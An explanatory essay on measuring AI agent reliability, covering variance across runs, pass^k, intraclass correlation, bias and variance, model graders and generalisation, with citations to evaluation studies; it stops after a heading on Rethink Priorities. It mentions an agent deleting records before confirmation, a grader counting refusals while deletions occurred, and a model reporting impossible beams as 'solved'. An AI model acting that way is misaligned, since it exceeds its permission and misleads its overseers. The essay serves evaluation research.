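Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub with automated tests that check whether the agent has fixed each one. They ran each model with two harnesses, nano-agent and R2E-Gym, both at the temperature the model's developers recommend and at temperature 0, for a total of 12 configurations. Running each configuration ten times on all 500 problems produced 60,000 trajectories, the full records of what an agent wrote and what its tools returned.

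The table gives the average share of tasks solved, with the standard deviation across the ten runs.

| Model and harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
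| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

For DeepSWE-preview, greedy decoding lowered the score by 11 points with one harness and 15 with the other, so a test at temperature 0 would have greatly understated the performance of the agent people use. Greedy decoding made little difference for the other two models. It is therefore generally better to test an agent at the settings its owner will use.

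Most published scores for coding agents come from one run of each task. In this study, the best and worst of ten such scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. A developer who reports a 3-point improvement from single runs may have had a lucky run. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, an evaluator needs 9 runs per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point difference, and 36 runs for a 1-point difference.

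Scores still varied between runs at temperature 0, both on the researchers' own servers and through the commercial service they used for Devstral-2. The spread was larger at temperature 0 in four of the six pairs, but ten runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely enough to show that greedy decoding makes scores more variable.

Greedy decoding delayed the point where two runs of the same task diverged. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token moved from the 5th to the 56th, which is still very early in trajectories of thousands of tokens or more. In one case at temperature 0, two runs of Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens while planning a change to Django, a web programming framework. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first agent searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong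 place and failed. The second searched the whole folder, found the right place and succeeded.

### Successes concentrate in certain tasks

Repeated runs of many tasks support two further measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed, both averaged over tasks. When k is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

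An evaluator can estimate pass^k and pass@k from m runs of a task, s of them successful, by considering a random pick of k of those runs. The estimate of pass^k is the chance that all k are successes, which is C(s, k)/C(m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate of pass@k is the chance that at least one is a success, which is 1 − C(m − s, k)/C(m, k). For a task with eight successes in ten runs and k = 5, the estimate of pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%, and the estimate of pass@5 is 100%, because any five of the ten runs include at least three successes.

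DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on average at its recommended temperature. If every task had that success rate, the agent would solve 0.5% of them (0.344⁵) five times in a row. The observed share, pass^5, was 15.5%, about thirty times as high. The agent would also solve 88% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but the observed share, pass@5, was only 53%. The agent solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never, so few tasks have a success rate near the 34.4% average.

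A streak of successes on one task is therefore much less surprising than the average rate suggests. If an agent succeeds five times on the same task, it is more likely that the task was easy than that the agent is far better than 34.4%. Someone who calculated the chance of that streak as 0.344⁵ would draw the less likely conclusion.

Retries helped even at temperature 0, which they could not have done if each agent's runs were exact copies. The largest gain from allowing five attempts instead of one was 24.9 points, for Devstral-2 with R2E-Gym at temperature 0.

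### Intraclass correlation and effective sample size

When tasks differ in difficulty, a second run of the same task tells an evaluator less about the agent's average performance than a run of a new task would. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, written ρ. Suppose an evaluator draws conditions at random from a wide set, where each condition could be a different task. The success rate p differs from one condition to the next, and the variance of these rates is the between-condition variance, σ_b². Inside one condition, results of 1 or 0 have variance p(1 − p), and the average of this over all conditions is the within-condition variance, σ_w². Then

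ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²).

ρ is 0 when every condition has the same success rate, and 1 when the agent always succeeds in some conditions and always fails in the rest. When ρ is 1, a second run of any condition adds no information.

If an agent has a mean success rate of 90%, a between-condition variance of 0.03 and a within-condition variance of 0.06, then ρ is 0.03/0.09, or one third. If the agent fails once in some condition, a second run in that condition will fail 40% of the time, compared with 10% for a run in a randomly chosen condition.

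With J conditions and m runs of each, the variance of the average score is σ_b²/J + σ_w²/(Jm). More runs per condition shrink only the second term. The same expression can also take the form

(σ_b² + σ_w²)/(Jm) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The first factor is the variance that Jm independent runs would give. The second, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect, a term from survey research for the factor by which grouping inflates the variance. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent runs that would carry as much information. For the 90% agent, a hundred runs can give very different precision:

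| Conditions × runs of each | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 1 | 100 | 3.0 points |
| 50 × 2 | 1.3 | 75 | 3.5 points |
| 20 × 5 | 2.3 | 43 | 4.6 points |
| 10 × 10 | 4 | 25 | 6.0 points |
| 1 × 100 | 34 | 2.9 | 17.5 points |

Ten independent runs of one condition are ten pieces of evidence about the success rate in that condition, and the bounds for a perfect record apply to that rate in full. When ρ is one third, the same ten runs count as only 2.5 independent runs for estimating the agent's average over all the conditions. More runs of that one condition could never raise this number above three, because the effective sample size levels off at 1/ρ.

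The same arithmetic applies to other groupings. Ten runs on one evening share a model version, a server load and the content of the websites they visit. If a website the agent depends on is down, all ten may fail. An evaluator who wants to know how the agent performs over a month learns more from one run on each of ten days.

### Measured values of ρ

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, estimated ρ for several AI systems on two sets of questions. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions, at three levels of difficulty, that call for reasoning and tools such as web search. The second was a set of 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests whether a system can find facts in several documents and combine them. In the main experiments, they ran every question 64 times, and another model judged whether each answer was correct.

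On GAIA, ρ ranged from 0.30 to 0.66 for GPT-4o and from 0.63 to 0.77 for GPT-5, both with web search. On FRAMES, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 across eight systems. At these values, ten runs of one question provide as much evidence about the average as 1.3 to 2.7 independent runs.

GPT-5 answered correctly in 44% of 1,664 runs on the 26 questions in GAIA's hardest level. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* includes a standard error formula that treats all runs as independent, which would give 1.2 points here. But with ρ at 0.63, the design effect is about 41, so the 1,664 runs provide about as much information as 41 independent runs, and the standard error is nearly 8 points. Mustahsan and colleagues report an interval of 28% to 60%, which matches the larger standard error.

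Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend ρ as a measure of an agent's consistency, with higher values meaning more predictable results. But ρ also depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty, so it can rise even when results become less predictable. On the same 26 questions, ρ rose from 0.30 for GPT-4o to 0.63 for GPT-5, which they describe as a gain in consistency. Their figures imply that the within-question variance also rose, from about 0.04 to 0.09, so GPT-5's results varied more from run to run. GPT-4o's results had little room to vary because it answered only 7% of the questions correctly.

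Estimates from a few runs per question were too high. For GPT-4o at the hardest level, the estimate fell from 0.43 with two runs per question to 0.30 with 64. This is probably because the formula uses the variance of the observed averages as the between-question variance, and those averages still contain some run-to-run noise. Subtracting an estimate of that noise, σ_w²/m, corrects most of the error.

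### Dividing a budget between runs and conditions

If the only limit is the total number of runs, one run in each of as many conditions as possible gives the most precise average. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, with 400 runs, using 100 questions four times each would give a standard error 68% lower than using ten questions 40 times each. They assume that the variance between questions is five times the variance within questions, which implies a higher ρ than any they measured. With equal variances, the reduction would still be 65%.

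Adding a condition usually takes work, though, because someone has to write the task, build its environment and check the grader. If setting up a condition takes as many resources as R runs, the best number of runs per condition is √(R × σ_w²/σ_b²). For the 90% agent, whose within-condition variance is twice its between-condition variance, the best number is ten if set-up takes as many resources as 50 runs, and two if it takes as many as two runs.

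Repeated runs also provide information that runs under new conditions cannot. An owner who will use the agent for one specific job needs to know its success rate on that job, so runs of other tasks are of limited use. With only one run per condition, an evaluator also cannot estimate ρ, because a failure could be due to either a hard condition or bad luck.

### A perfect record gives no estimate of ρ

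Suppose the evaluator tests ten conditions ten times each, and all 100 runs succeed. The results don't vary between conditions or within them, so both estimated variances are zero and the formula for ρ becomes 0/0.

The missing value affects what we can conclude from the record. If all conditions share one success rate, the 100 runs are independent and the 95% lower bound on that rate is 97%. If instead the agent always succeeds in some conditions and always fails in others, the 90 repeats add no evidence. The evaluator has then observed only ten conditions, and the 95% lower bound on the share of conditions where the agent succeeds is 74%. Both possibilities fit the record perfectly, so further analysis of the same 100 results cannot show which is correct.

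The evaluator can borrow a value of ρ from harder tasks, where the agent sometimes fails, or from an earlier version of the agent. But ρ varied so much between models and question sets in the GAIA and FRAMES results that a borrowed value is a rough guide at best, so a cautious evaluator would also report the bound for ρ = 1. The ten refusals all come from one request, so even a few failures among them would not have made it possible to estimate ρ, because estimating how much conditions differ takes at least two conditions.

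## What can low variance hide?

An agent that deletes the customer records in all ten runs is as consistent as one that refuses to delete them in all ten. Repeating a test reveals the part of an agent's error that changes from run to run. Someone has to compare the outcomes with the right answer to find the part that stays the same.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians split the expected squared error of a result X, whose correct value is t, into two terms:

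E[(X − t)²] = (E[X] − t)² + Var(X).

The first term is the squared bias, where bias is the gap between the average result and the correct value. The second is the variance, the spread of the results around their own average. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the correct value is 1. An agent with success rate p then has squared bias (1 − p)² and variance p(1 − p), which add to its failure rate, 1 − p.

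| Success rate | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The variance is zero for both the worst possible agent and the best.

Language models do make steady errors like this. Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions*, gave three models 993 practice questions for a certificate in Scrum, a method of organising software teams. They ran each model five times with each of three prompting styles. Average accuracy ranged from about 90% to 97%, and the standard deviation between runs never exceeded 0.6 percentage points. Yet all three models, with every prompting style, answered "true" to the statement that a team's list of planned work "might commit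 to a Product Goal". The answer key marks it false because "might" makes the commitment optional, while the official guide makes it compulsory.

The answer key can also be at fault. All three models gave the same answer to a question about where a team should record its improvements. That answer was marked wrong, but Vilar and colleagues consider it defensible because the question is ambiguous.

### How much of the error is variance?

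In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how language models' errors divide between bias and variance. They wanted to know whether very capable AI systems would fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal, which would appear as bias, or by acting erratically, which would appear as variance. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the variance summed over all questions, divided by the total error.

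They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, software problems and questions about AI safety. They usually drew at least 30 samples per question, each with a different random seed. For the software problems, they recorded which automated tests each attempt passed and used the squared-error split. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the split for probability distributions, and other versions gave similar results.

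Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions were also harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more incoherent, even though average accuracy was similar. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy.

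A high share of variance does not mean a poor model. In the yes-or-no table above, the share equals the success rate, so it rises as the agent improves. Comparing long and short attempts is more informative than comparing models, because accuracy barely differed between long and short attempts.

Hägele and colleagues also averaged the answer probabilities from several o4-mini samples. Averaging E samples cut the variance to about 1/E of the original and left the bias unchanged. Averaging repeated samples can therefore make a model's answers steadier without making them more correct on average.

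They conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to fail erratically than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This extrapolates a long way from tasks with known correct answers. As they acknowledge, if developers train a model towards a badly chosen objective, bias could come to dominate as the model improves. An evaluator who shared the developers' mistake about the objective would not see this bias either.

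### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, tested how much agents' other qualities had improved as their accuracy rose. They evaluated 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so they used the other 26.

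Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed that setting. The researchers then tested five paraphrases of each task, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and data formats that the tools used. After each task, the agent rated its confidence that it had succeeded.

Their outcome-consistency score for a task is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of its runs that succeeded. The variance of a yes-or-no result is at most 0.25, and the score is one minus the observed variance as a fraction of that maximum:

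1 − p̂(1 − p̂)/0.25 = (2p̂ − 1)².

An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does an agent that fails all five. One or four successes give a score of 0.36, and two or three give 0.04. The score falls faster than plain agreement. With four successes, six of the ten possible pairs of runs still match, but the score is only 0.36. Five runs also overstate consistency on average. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but its expected score over five independent runs is 0.2, because some sets of five agree by luck.

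The final score is an average over tasks and needs to be read alongside accuracy. In Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, a table of results for individual agents, the agent with the highest outcome consistency, 0.72, solved only 20.0% of tasks. The most accurate agent listed solved 74.7% and scored 0.64. Part of this difference comes from how the score is calculated. If each agent succeeded at its overall rate on every task, the weaker one would score 0.36 and the stronger one 0.24, because 20% is further from 50% than 74.7% is. Consistent failure does not raise pass^k, the chance that k runs all succeed.

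Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and newer models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Princeton's *Key Findings* attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a task. Given the scoring formula, another possible reason is that smaller models fail every trial on more tasks.

In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, most agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but paraphrased instructions reduced some agents' accuracy much more than others'. The researchers caution that they tested only some of the faults and format changes an agent would meet in use.

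Calibration, the match between stated confidence and observed success, improved noticeably in recent models. An agent that solves 75% of its tasks and always states 75% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its owner cannot tell from that confidence which results to check. Discrimination measures how often, across pairs of one success and one failure, the agent was more confident about the success. It generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.

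The study has several limitations. It covers two benchmarks with one harness each, and another harness could give different results. Running agents at temperature 0 may make them look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. Another language model judged whether agents broke safety rules. The overall reliability score, which rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, depends on how the researchers weighted its parts.

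### A steady total with changing items

Two runs of a benchmark can give nearly the same total score while many individual results change. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, gave models engineering problems, some of them physically impossible. In one type, a turbine disk spins so fast that it would burst, so the requested stresses do not exist and the model should answer "cannot solve".

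In October 2026, Claude Opus 5 was run twice on the same 18 impossible disks. It rejected 9 in the first run and 8 in the second, but gave the same verdict on only 11. Four disks went from rejected to accepted, and three went the other way. Rejecting disks at random at those two rates would produce 9 matching verdicts on average, so the model's first verdict on a disk was little help in predicting its second. The usual test for paired results showed no difference between the runs (P = 1), because it only compares the number of changes in each direction.

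The total was not steady either. When Yang and Wang gave the model the same disks and ordinary prompt about nine days after the first run, it rejected 13. They could not rule out a change in how the provider served the model.

The same model was much more consistent on 20 steel beams carrying more load than they could bear. It rejected 1 beam the first time and 2 the second. Its verdicts matched on 19 beams, but 18 of those were impossible beams that it failed to reject both times. Some of its replies noted that the load exceeded the beam's limit and still reported the problem as "solved". In five separate questions that asked only for the collapse load, the model had calculated it accurately every time.

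The spread of total scores across runs gives a rough idea of how many individual items change result between runs. If the items vary independently and p is the chance of a correct answer on an item, the variance of the total is the sum of p(1 − p) over all items. The expected number of items that change between two runs is the sum of 2p(1 − p), or twice that variance. In the Scrum study, the largest standard deviation was 0.583 percentage points, or 5.8 questions out of 993. Twice the square of 5.8 is about 67, so two runs should differ on about 67 questions, even though their totals would usually be within 12 of each other.

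The Princeton score for paraphrases can also hide changes that cancel out. It divides accuracy on the paraphrased tasks by accuracy on the originals and caps the result at 1. If paraphrasing made an agent fail ten tasks it had solved and solve ten it had failed, the score would still be 1.

### The same pass by different routes

Suppose someone has confirmed that the agent should delete the customer records. In one run the agent finds the records, reads the confirmation, deletes the records and writes a log entry. In another it finds the records, deletes them, reads the confirmation and writes the log entry. Both runs leave the database in the same correct state, so a grader that checks only the final state passes both, even though in the second run the agent deleted the records before it knew it was allowed to.

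Rabanser and colleagues measure such differences with two trajectory-consistency scores. The first compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs. The two deletion runs would score 1 on this measure. The second counts the fewest actions that must be inserted, removed or replaced to turn one sequence into the other, divides that count by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. The deletion runs differ by two edits and the longer sequence has four actions, so their score is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5.

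The tested agents tended to choose similar types of action from run to run, but in a different order. The GAIA agent with 74.7% accuracy scored 0.69 on types of action and 0.49 on order. A different order is often harmless, and in creative work variety may be welcome. Order matters more when an auditor has to check that the agent followed a procedure. Resource use also varied. The same agent's resource score of 0.66 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 42% of the mean in measures such as time and money.

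A pass mark can also hide how narrowly a system passed. The Scrum certificate requires 85% on about 80 questions, or 68 correct answers. At their best accuracy in the study, Gemini 3 Flash (97.5%) would average 78 correct answers and DeepSeek Chat 3.2 (90.7%) between 72 and 73. If the exam drew its questions at random from the same set, Gemini would almost never fail and DeepSeek would pass about 97% of the time. Each could easily pass ten exams in a row, but slightly harder questions would lower DeepSeek's pass rate much more.

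### Graders that agree with themselves

Many evaluators use a language model to grade answers because checking long ones by hand is slow. They often test the grader by running it again on the same answers, which measures its agreement with itself.

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, had 12 models give yes-or-no verdicts on 534 items that a person had labelled. They ran each model five times at temperature 0 with each of three prompts. Agreement between runs was at least 95.54% for every combination of model and prompt, counting matching verdicts whether or not they were correct. In a separate check against the human labels, the best combination was also mostly right, with an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that deserved a flag with the share of answers deserving a flag that got one, and its maximum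 is 1.

A grader's agreement with itself is a poorer guide to its agreement with people when the judgment is more subjective. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports that two graders repeated their own scores 97.3% and 92.3% of the time but agreed only to a limited extent with human ratings. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a grader marked and categorised passages in AI-generated stories for five African communities. Its categories matched between runs 87.5% of the time on average. Its strict F1 against human annotations was only 0.08 for Hausa and 0.07 for Xhosa, and looser measures gave at most 0.46 for these languages.

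A model grader that disagrees with people is not always wrong, because people also disagree with one another. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner* (2026) compares three model graders with three human annotators on human-rights cases. Each grader's scores correlated weakly with the average human score, at 0.16 to 0.33. But the annotators' agreement with one another, corrected for chance, was 0.09 to 0.14, so even an excellent grader might have correlated weakly with their average.

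Repeating the grading does not remove a grader's consistent preference. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) reports that a grader at temperature 1 agreed with itself 86% of the time, while different graders agreed with each other 76% of the time. Some graders favour whichever of two answers comes first. A majority vote over many repetitions in the same order would reduce random variation but keep this preference. Swapping the order would expose it.

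A faulty answer key has a similar effect. If the key is wrong, an agent that does the right thing in five runs receives five failures and an outcome-consistency score of 1. This may be why, in the Princeton study, removing the 24 faulty τ-bench tasks clearly raised accuracy and improved calibration but did not reliably improve consistency.

In the deletion test, a grader that read only the agent's replies could count ten refusals even if the agent deleted the records every time.

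### Why low variance is still useful

A steady fault is easier to repair than an occasional one. If an agent deletes the records every time a request contains the word "stale", an engineer can reproduce the fault and see within a few runs whether a change to the prompt has fixed it. If the agent deleted them in only one run out of a hundred, the engineer would need 299 clean runs to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below 1%. A known steady fault is also easy to forecast for the same request, but only forecasts scored on new cases would show how well it can be predicted for other requests.

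Low variance also makes differences between systems easier to detect. Vilar and colleagues point out that their models kept the same ranking across runs, so the differences between them were unlikely to be due to chance in a single run. At the largest standard deviation they observed, an average of five runs has a standard error of 0.26 points, while the best scores of Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat 3.2 differed by almost seven points.

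A biased grader can still be useful for comparing two systems if its bias affects both equally. A grader that marks every answer five points too high still ranks them correctly, but one that favours long answers may rank them wrongly if one system writes more than the other.

Averaging or voting can reduce variance, but this works best for answers, which a system can produce several times before anyone uses one. Hägele and colleagues note that it is impractical for many actions, because the agent usually cannot restore the earlier state and try again. An owner could ask an agent ten times whether to delete some records and follow the majority answer, but could not average over ten actual deletions, because the first would already have removed the records.

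Asking a different question may fix a consistent error. Yang and Wang tested Opus 5 on 40 new impossible designs for beams and disks. When they asked for a full set of answers, it accepted 21 of them. When they asked only whether the load or speed was possible, it rejected all 40 and did not reject any of the 40 possible designs.

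## Does agreement on one task carry over to new conditions?

Suppose the company's owner hears about the ten refusals and concludes that the agent will also decline an unconfirmed request to delete old emails. That conclusion needs two premises:

1. Agreement: the agent declined on every run when someone asked it to delete customer records.
2. Similarity: the email request resembles the customer-record request in whatever makes the agent decline.

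The ten runs support only the agreement premise. The similarity premise is about the cause of the refusals, and several causes would produce ten refusals in ten runs. If the agent declines because nobody has confirmed the deletion, it will probably decline to delete the emails too. If it declines because the request mentions customers, or because the description of the database tool warns that deletions are permanent, it may delete the emails.

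### Why more runs of the same prompt do not help

Suppose the owner thinks there is a 60% chance that one success rate covers both requests and a 40% chance that the two rates are unrelated. Suppose also that the owner initially treats every success rate as equally plausible. Ten refusals about customer records then have the same probability, 1/11, whether or not the requests share a rate, so they leave the 60% unchanged. The chance that the agent declines the first email request is 0.6 × 11/12 + 0.4 × 1/2, or 75%. A thousand refusals about customer records would raise this to almost 80%, and more refusals could not raise it above 80%.

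A single email run is more informative. If the agent declines, the probability that the requests share a rate rises from 60% to 73%, and the chance that the agent declines the next email request rises to 85%. If it deletes the emails, the probability of a shared rate falls to 20%.

The 60% has to come from somewhere other than the repeated runs.

### Mill's question

In Book III of *A System of Logic* (1843), the philosopher John Stuart Mill asked why a single instance is sometimes enough for a general conclusion, while in other cases a huge number of agreeing instances is not. When a chemist carefully measures the properties of a new substance, other chemists expect every pure sample to have them. But one trustworthy witness who reported a grey crow from an unexplored region would outweigh all the black crows anyone has ever seen. Europeans had once been just as sure, wrongly, that all swans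 were white.

Mill answered that people already know, from other experience, which kinds of property tend to vary. Animals of one species differ more in colour than in anatomy, so a report of a black swan was believable in a way that a report of people with their heads below their shoulders was not, even though nobody in Europe had seen either. People could learn this only from experience of other species, not from counting more white swans.

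People learn over a lifetime which changes in a situation won't affect how other people behave. A manager can assume, without testing it, that an employee who won't delete "old" records without confirmation won't delete "stale" ones either. It is much less clear which changes make no difference to a language model, and intuitions about people are a poor guide, so this knowledge has to come mostly from experiments that change one thing at a time.

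### Exchangeable cases

Statisticians use exchangeability to say when tested cases can stand for untested ones. Outcomes are exchangeable for an observer who considers every ordering of them equally probable. If ten runs of one prompt include one deletion, for example, the deletion is as likely to be in the third run as in the tenth. But if the tenth run uses the email request instead, and the observer has any reason to think that emails might be different, the deletion is more likely to be in the tenth run than in the third. The outcomes are then not exchangeable, so the first nine runs cannot simply stand for the tenth.

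An evaluator can make cases exchangeable by drawing them at random. Suppose the evaluator randomly draws ten requests from the log of everything employees asked for last year, and the agent handles all ten correctly. Because the draw was random, the 74% lower bound applies to the agent's average success rate across the whole log. The bound does not apply to next year's requests if employees start asking for different things.

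*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) builds this idea into a statistical model of test scores. It treats test items and prompt wordings as random draws, so its estimates cover all the items and wordings that could have been drawn. It treats the language model and temperature as fixed, because evaluators usually choose these deliberately and do not want to generalise to others. In practice, however, nobody has a complete list of the ways to ask for a deletion. If the evaluator draws from fifty paraphrases written by a language model, the results cover the kind of paraphrases that model writes, and real employees may phrase their requests differently.

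### The fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists who study language ran into the same problem decades ago. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment that the psychologist Herbert Clark made well known in 1973. Suppose people can spell nouns and verbs equally well on average. One researcher tests many people on a list of nouns and verbs and finds that they spell the nouns better. Another researcher uses different words and finds the opposite. Both results can be statistically significant, and both may hold up with new participants, because the nouns are easier than the verbs on the first list and harder on the second, but neither result supports a claim about nouns and verbs in general.

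Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Each researcher sampled people and allowed for differences among them, but treated the choice of words as if it made no difference. Testing more people on the same words would only make each researcher more confident in a wrong conclusion.

Ball and colleagues at Microsoft checked whether evaluators of language models risk the same mistake. They gave GPT-4 lists that repeated two words and asked how many times one of them appeared. Each percentage in the table comes from 500 trials with newly generated lists.

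| List length | Original version | Different words | Uneven mix of words | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0% | 91.2% | 70.2% | 96.6% |
| 20 | 48.2% | 29.6% | 30.8% | 76.2% |
| 40 | 12.6% | 7.6% | 17.6% | 21.0% |

The original version asked about "mango" and "peach" in roughly equal numbers. One variant replaced these words with "airedale" and "aspidistra", and another made about 70% of the items mangoes. The reworded version only moved the list in front of the question. For lists of 20, the usual formula gives the original score a margin of error of about 4 points, but the rewording changed the score by 28 points. As Ball and colleagues point out, the formula covers only the variation from one random list to the next, so the true margin is at least as large as the formula gives.

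A change's effect on one task was also a poor guide to its effect on another. Writing each number next to a person's name raised GPT-4's accuracy at finding the median of 11 numbers from 68% to 90%, but cut its accuracy at sorting them from 95% to 52%. Even the order of the numbers in a multiplication affected GPT-4's accuracy, which was 69% when a two-digit number came before a four-digit number and 80% the other way round.

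GPT-4 is several generations old, and the prompts did not ask it to work step by step, so these error rates are weak evidence about current models. Counting may also be unusually hard for the type of network that language models use. Ball and colleagues accept that the problem could be negligible on other tasks, but argue that evaluators should test this rather than assume it.

Later work on counting has separated these effects. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) kept the wording and the make-up of the lists constant, and found that accuracy still depended on the kind of thing the model was counting. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) used the same instruction for lists of common words, rare words and random strings, and tested paraphrases of the instruction separately.

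### Claims of fragility can be too broad as well

An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake and conclude from a few changed results that a model is fragile. In the 2025 study GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote 50 new versions of each of 100 school-level maths problems, with different names and numbers. The 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions, and the researchers took this as a sign that language models do not reason properly.

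Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of those models. Their analysis allowed for differences in difficulty between problems and did not treat the 50 new versions of each problem as independent. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers on average, which makes the arithmetic harder, and adjusting for this explained half of those eight cases. Five of the eight models showed no significant change under any of four alternative prompt formats.

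This weakens the claim that all language models break down when someone changes the names and numbers. It does not prove that the other 12 models were unaffected, because a test with only 100 original problems could have missed modest drops.

Random variation between runs can also look like sensitivity to wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns against treating one output as typical of a prompt. If an agent declines 80% of the time whatever the wording, and the evaluator tries each of two wordings once, the outcomes will differ 32% of the time. Even ten runs per wording can be too few to rule out chance. Suppose the agent declines in all ten runs when asked to "clear" the records, but deletes them in three of ten runs when asked to "purge" them. If the wording made no difference, three deletions among twenty runs would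 all fall on the same wording 21% of the time.

### Reworded prompts and neighbouring tasks

Consistent answers to one wording of a question are little evidence that a model will answer paraphrases consistently. In *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, Flouro and Chadwick (2026) tested a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on paraphrases of the same question. They used greedy decoding, which removes nearly all of the variation between repeated runs, so repeating one wording would have produced the same answer almost every time. Across paraphrases, the most common answer accounted for only 23.8% of responses on average. Some of the disagreement was only about the format of the answer, and a model this small is a poor guide to larger ones. Flouro and Chadwick's company also has a patent pending on its work in this area, including a method for making models more consistent.

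One of their examples shows that agreement across rewordings doesn't show that the answers are correct either. When asked for the largest planet, the original model gave a mixture of answers, including Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn. A compressed version of the model answered "the largest planet is the sun" to six of the ten paraphrases.

A model that is more robust than another on one set of questions may be less robust on a different set. In *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models at temperature 0 on prompts from six datasets. They changed the politeness, spacing, punctuation, length or sentence form of each prompt, and measured how far the meaning of the answer moved from the answer to the original, with zero meaning no change. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved less than Gemini 2.5 Flash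 (0.068 against 0.095). On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, it moved more (0.188 against 0.112).

Omar and colleagues used only 16 prompts from each dataset, and their scores measure whether answers were consistent, not whether they were correct. But their finding that the effect of rewording varies by model fits the Princeton tests, in which paraphrased instructions reduced performance much more for some agents than for others.

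Some evaluators change the task itself slightly, rather than just its wording, in a way that should make it neither easier nor harder. In *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson wrote 60 templates for programming problems. One asks for a function that adds up the even numbers between two positions in a list. Filling in positions 1 and 8 gives one problem, and filling in 100 and 200 gives a neighbouring one that takes the same programming skill to solve.

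One study collected 1.32 million answers from 22 models and checked them by running the code. The problems were grouped into neighbourhoods of similar problems. The models solved every problem in some neighbourhoods and none in others, but in a significant share they solved only some. Setting the temperature to 0 made some models more likely to solve the same problem on every attempt, but had little effect on overall accuracy. The models were of the GPT-4o generation, so newer ones probably miss fewer problems within a neighbourhood.

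### Steady choices between gambles

Mikaelson and colleagues at the research organisation Rethink Priorities measured how consistently models responded when tasks were repeated or reworded, then changed conditions that might affect the responses.

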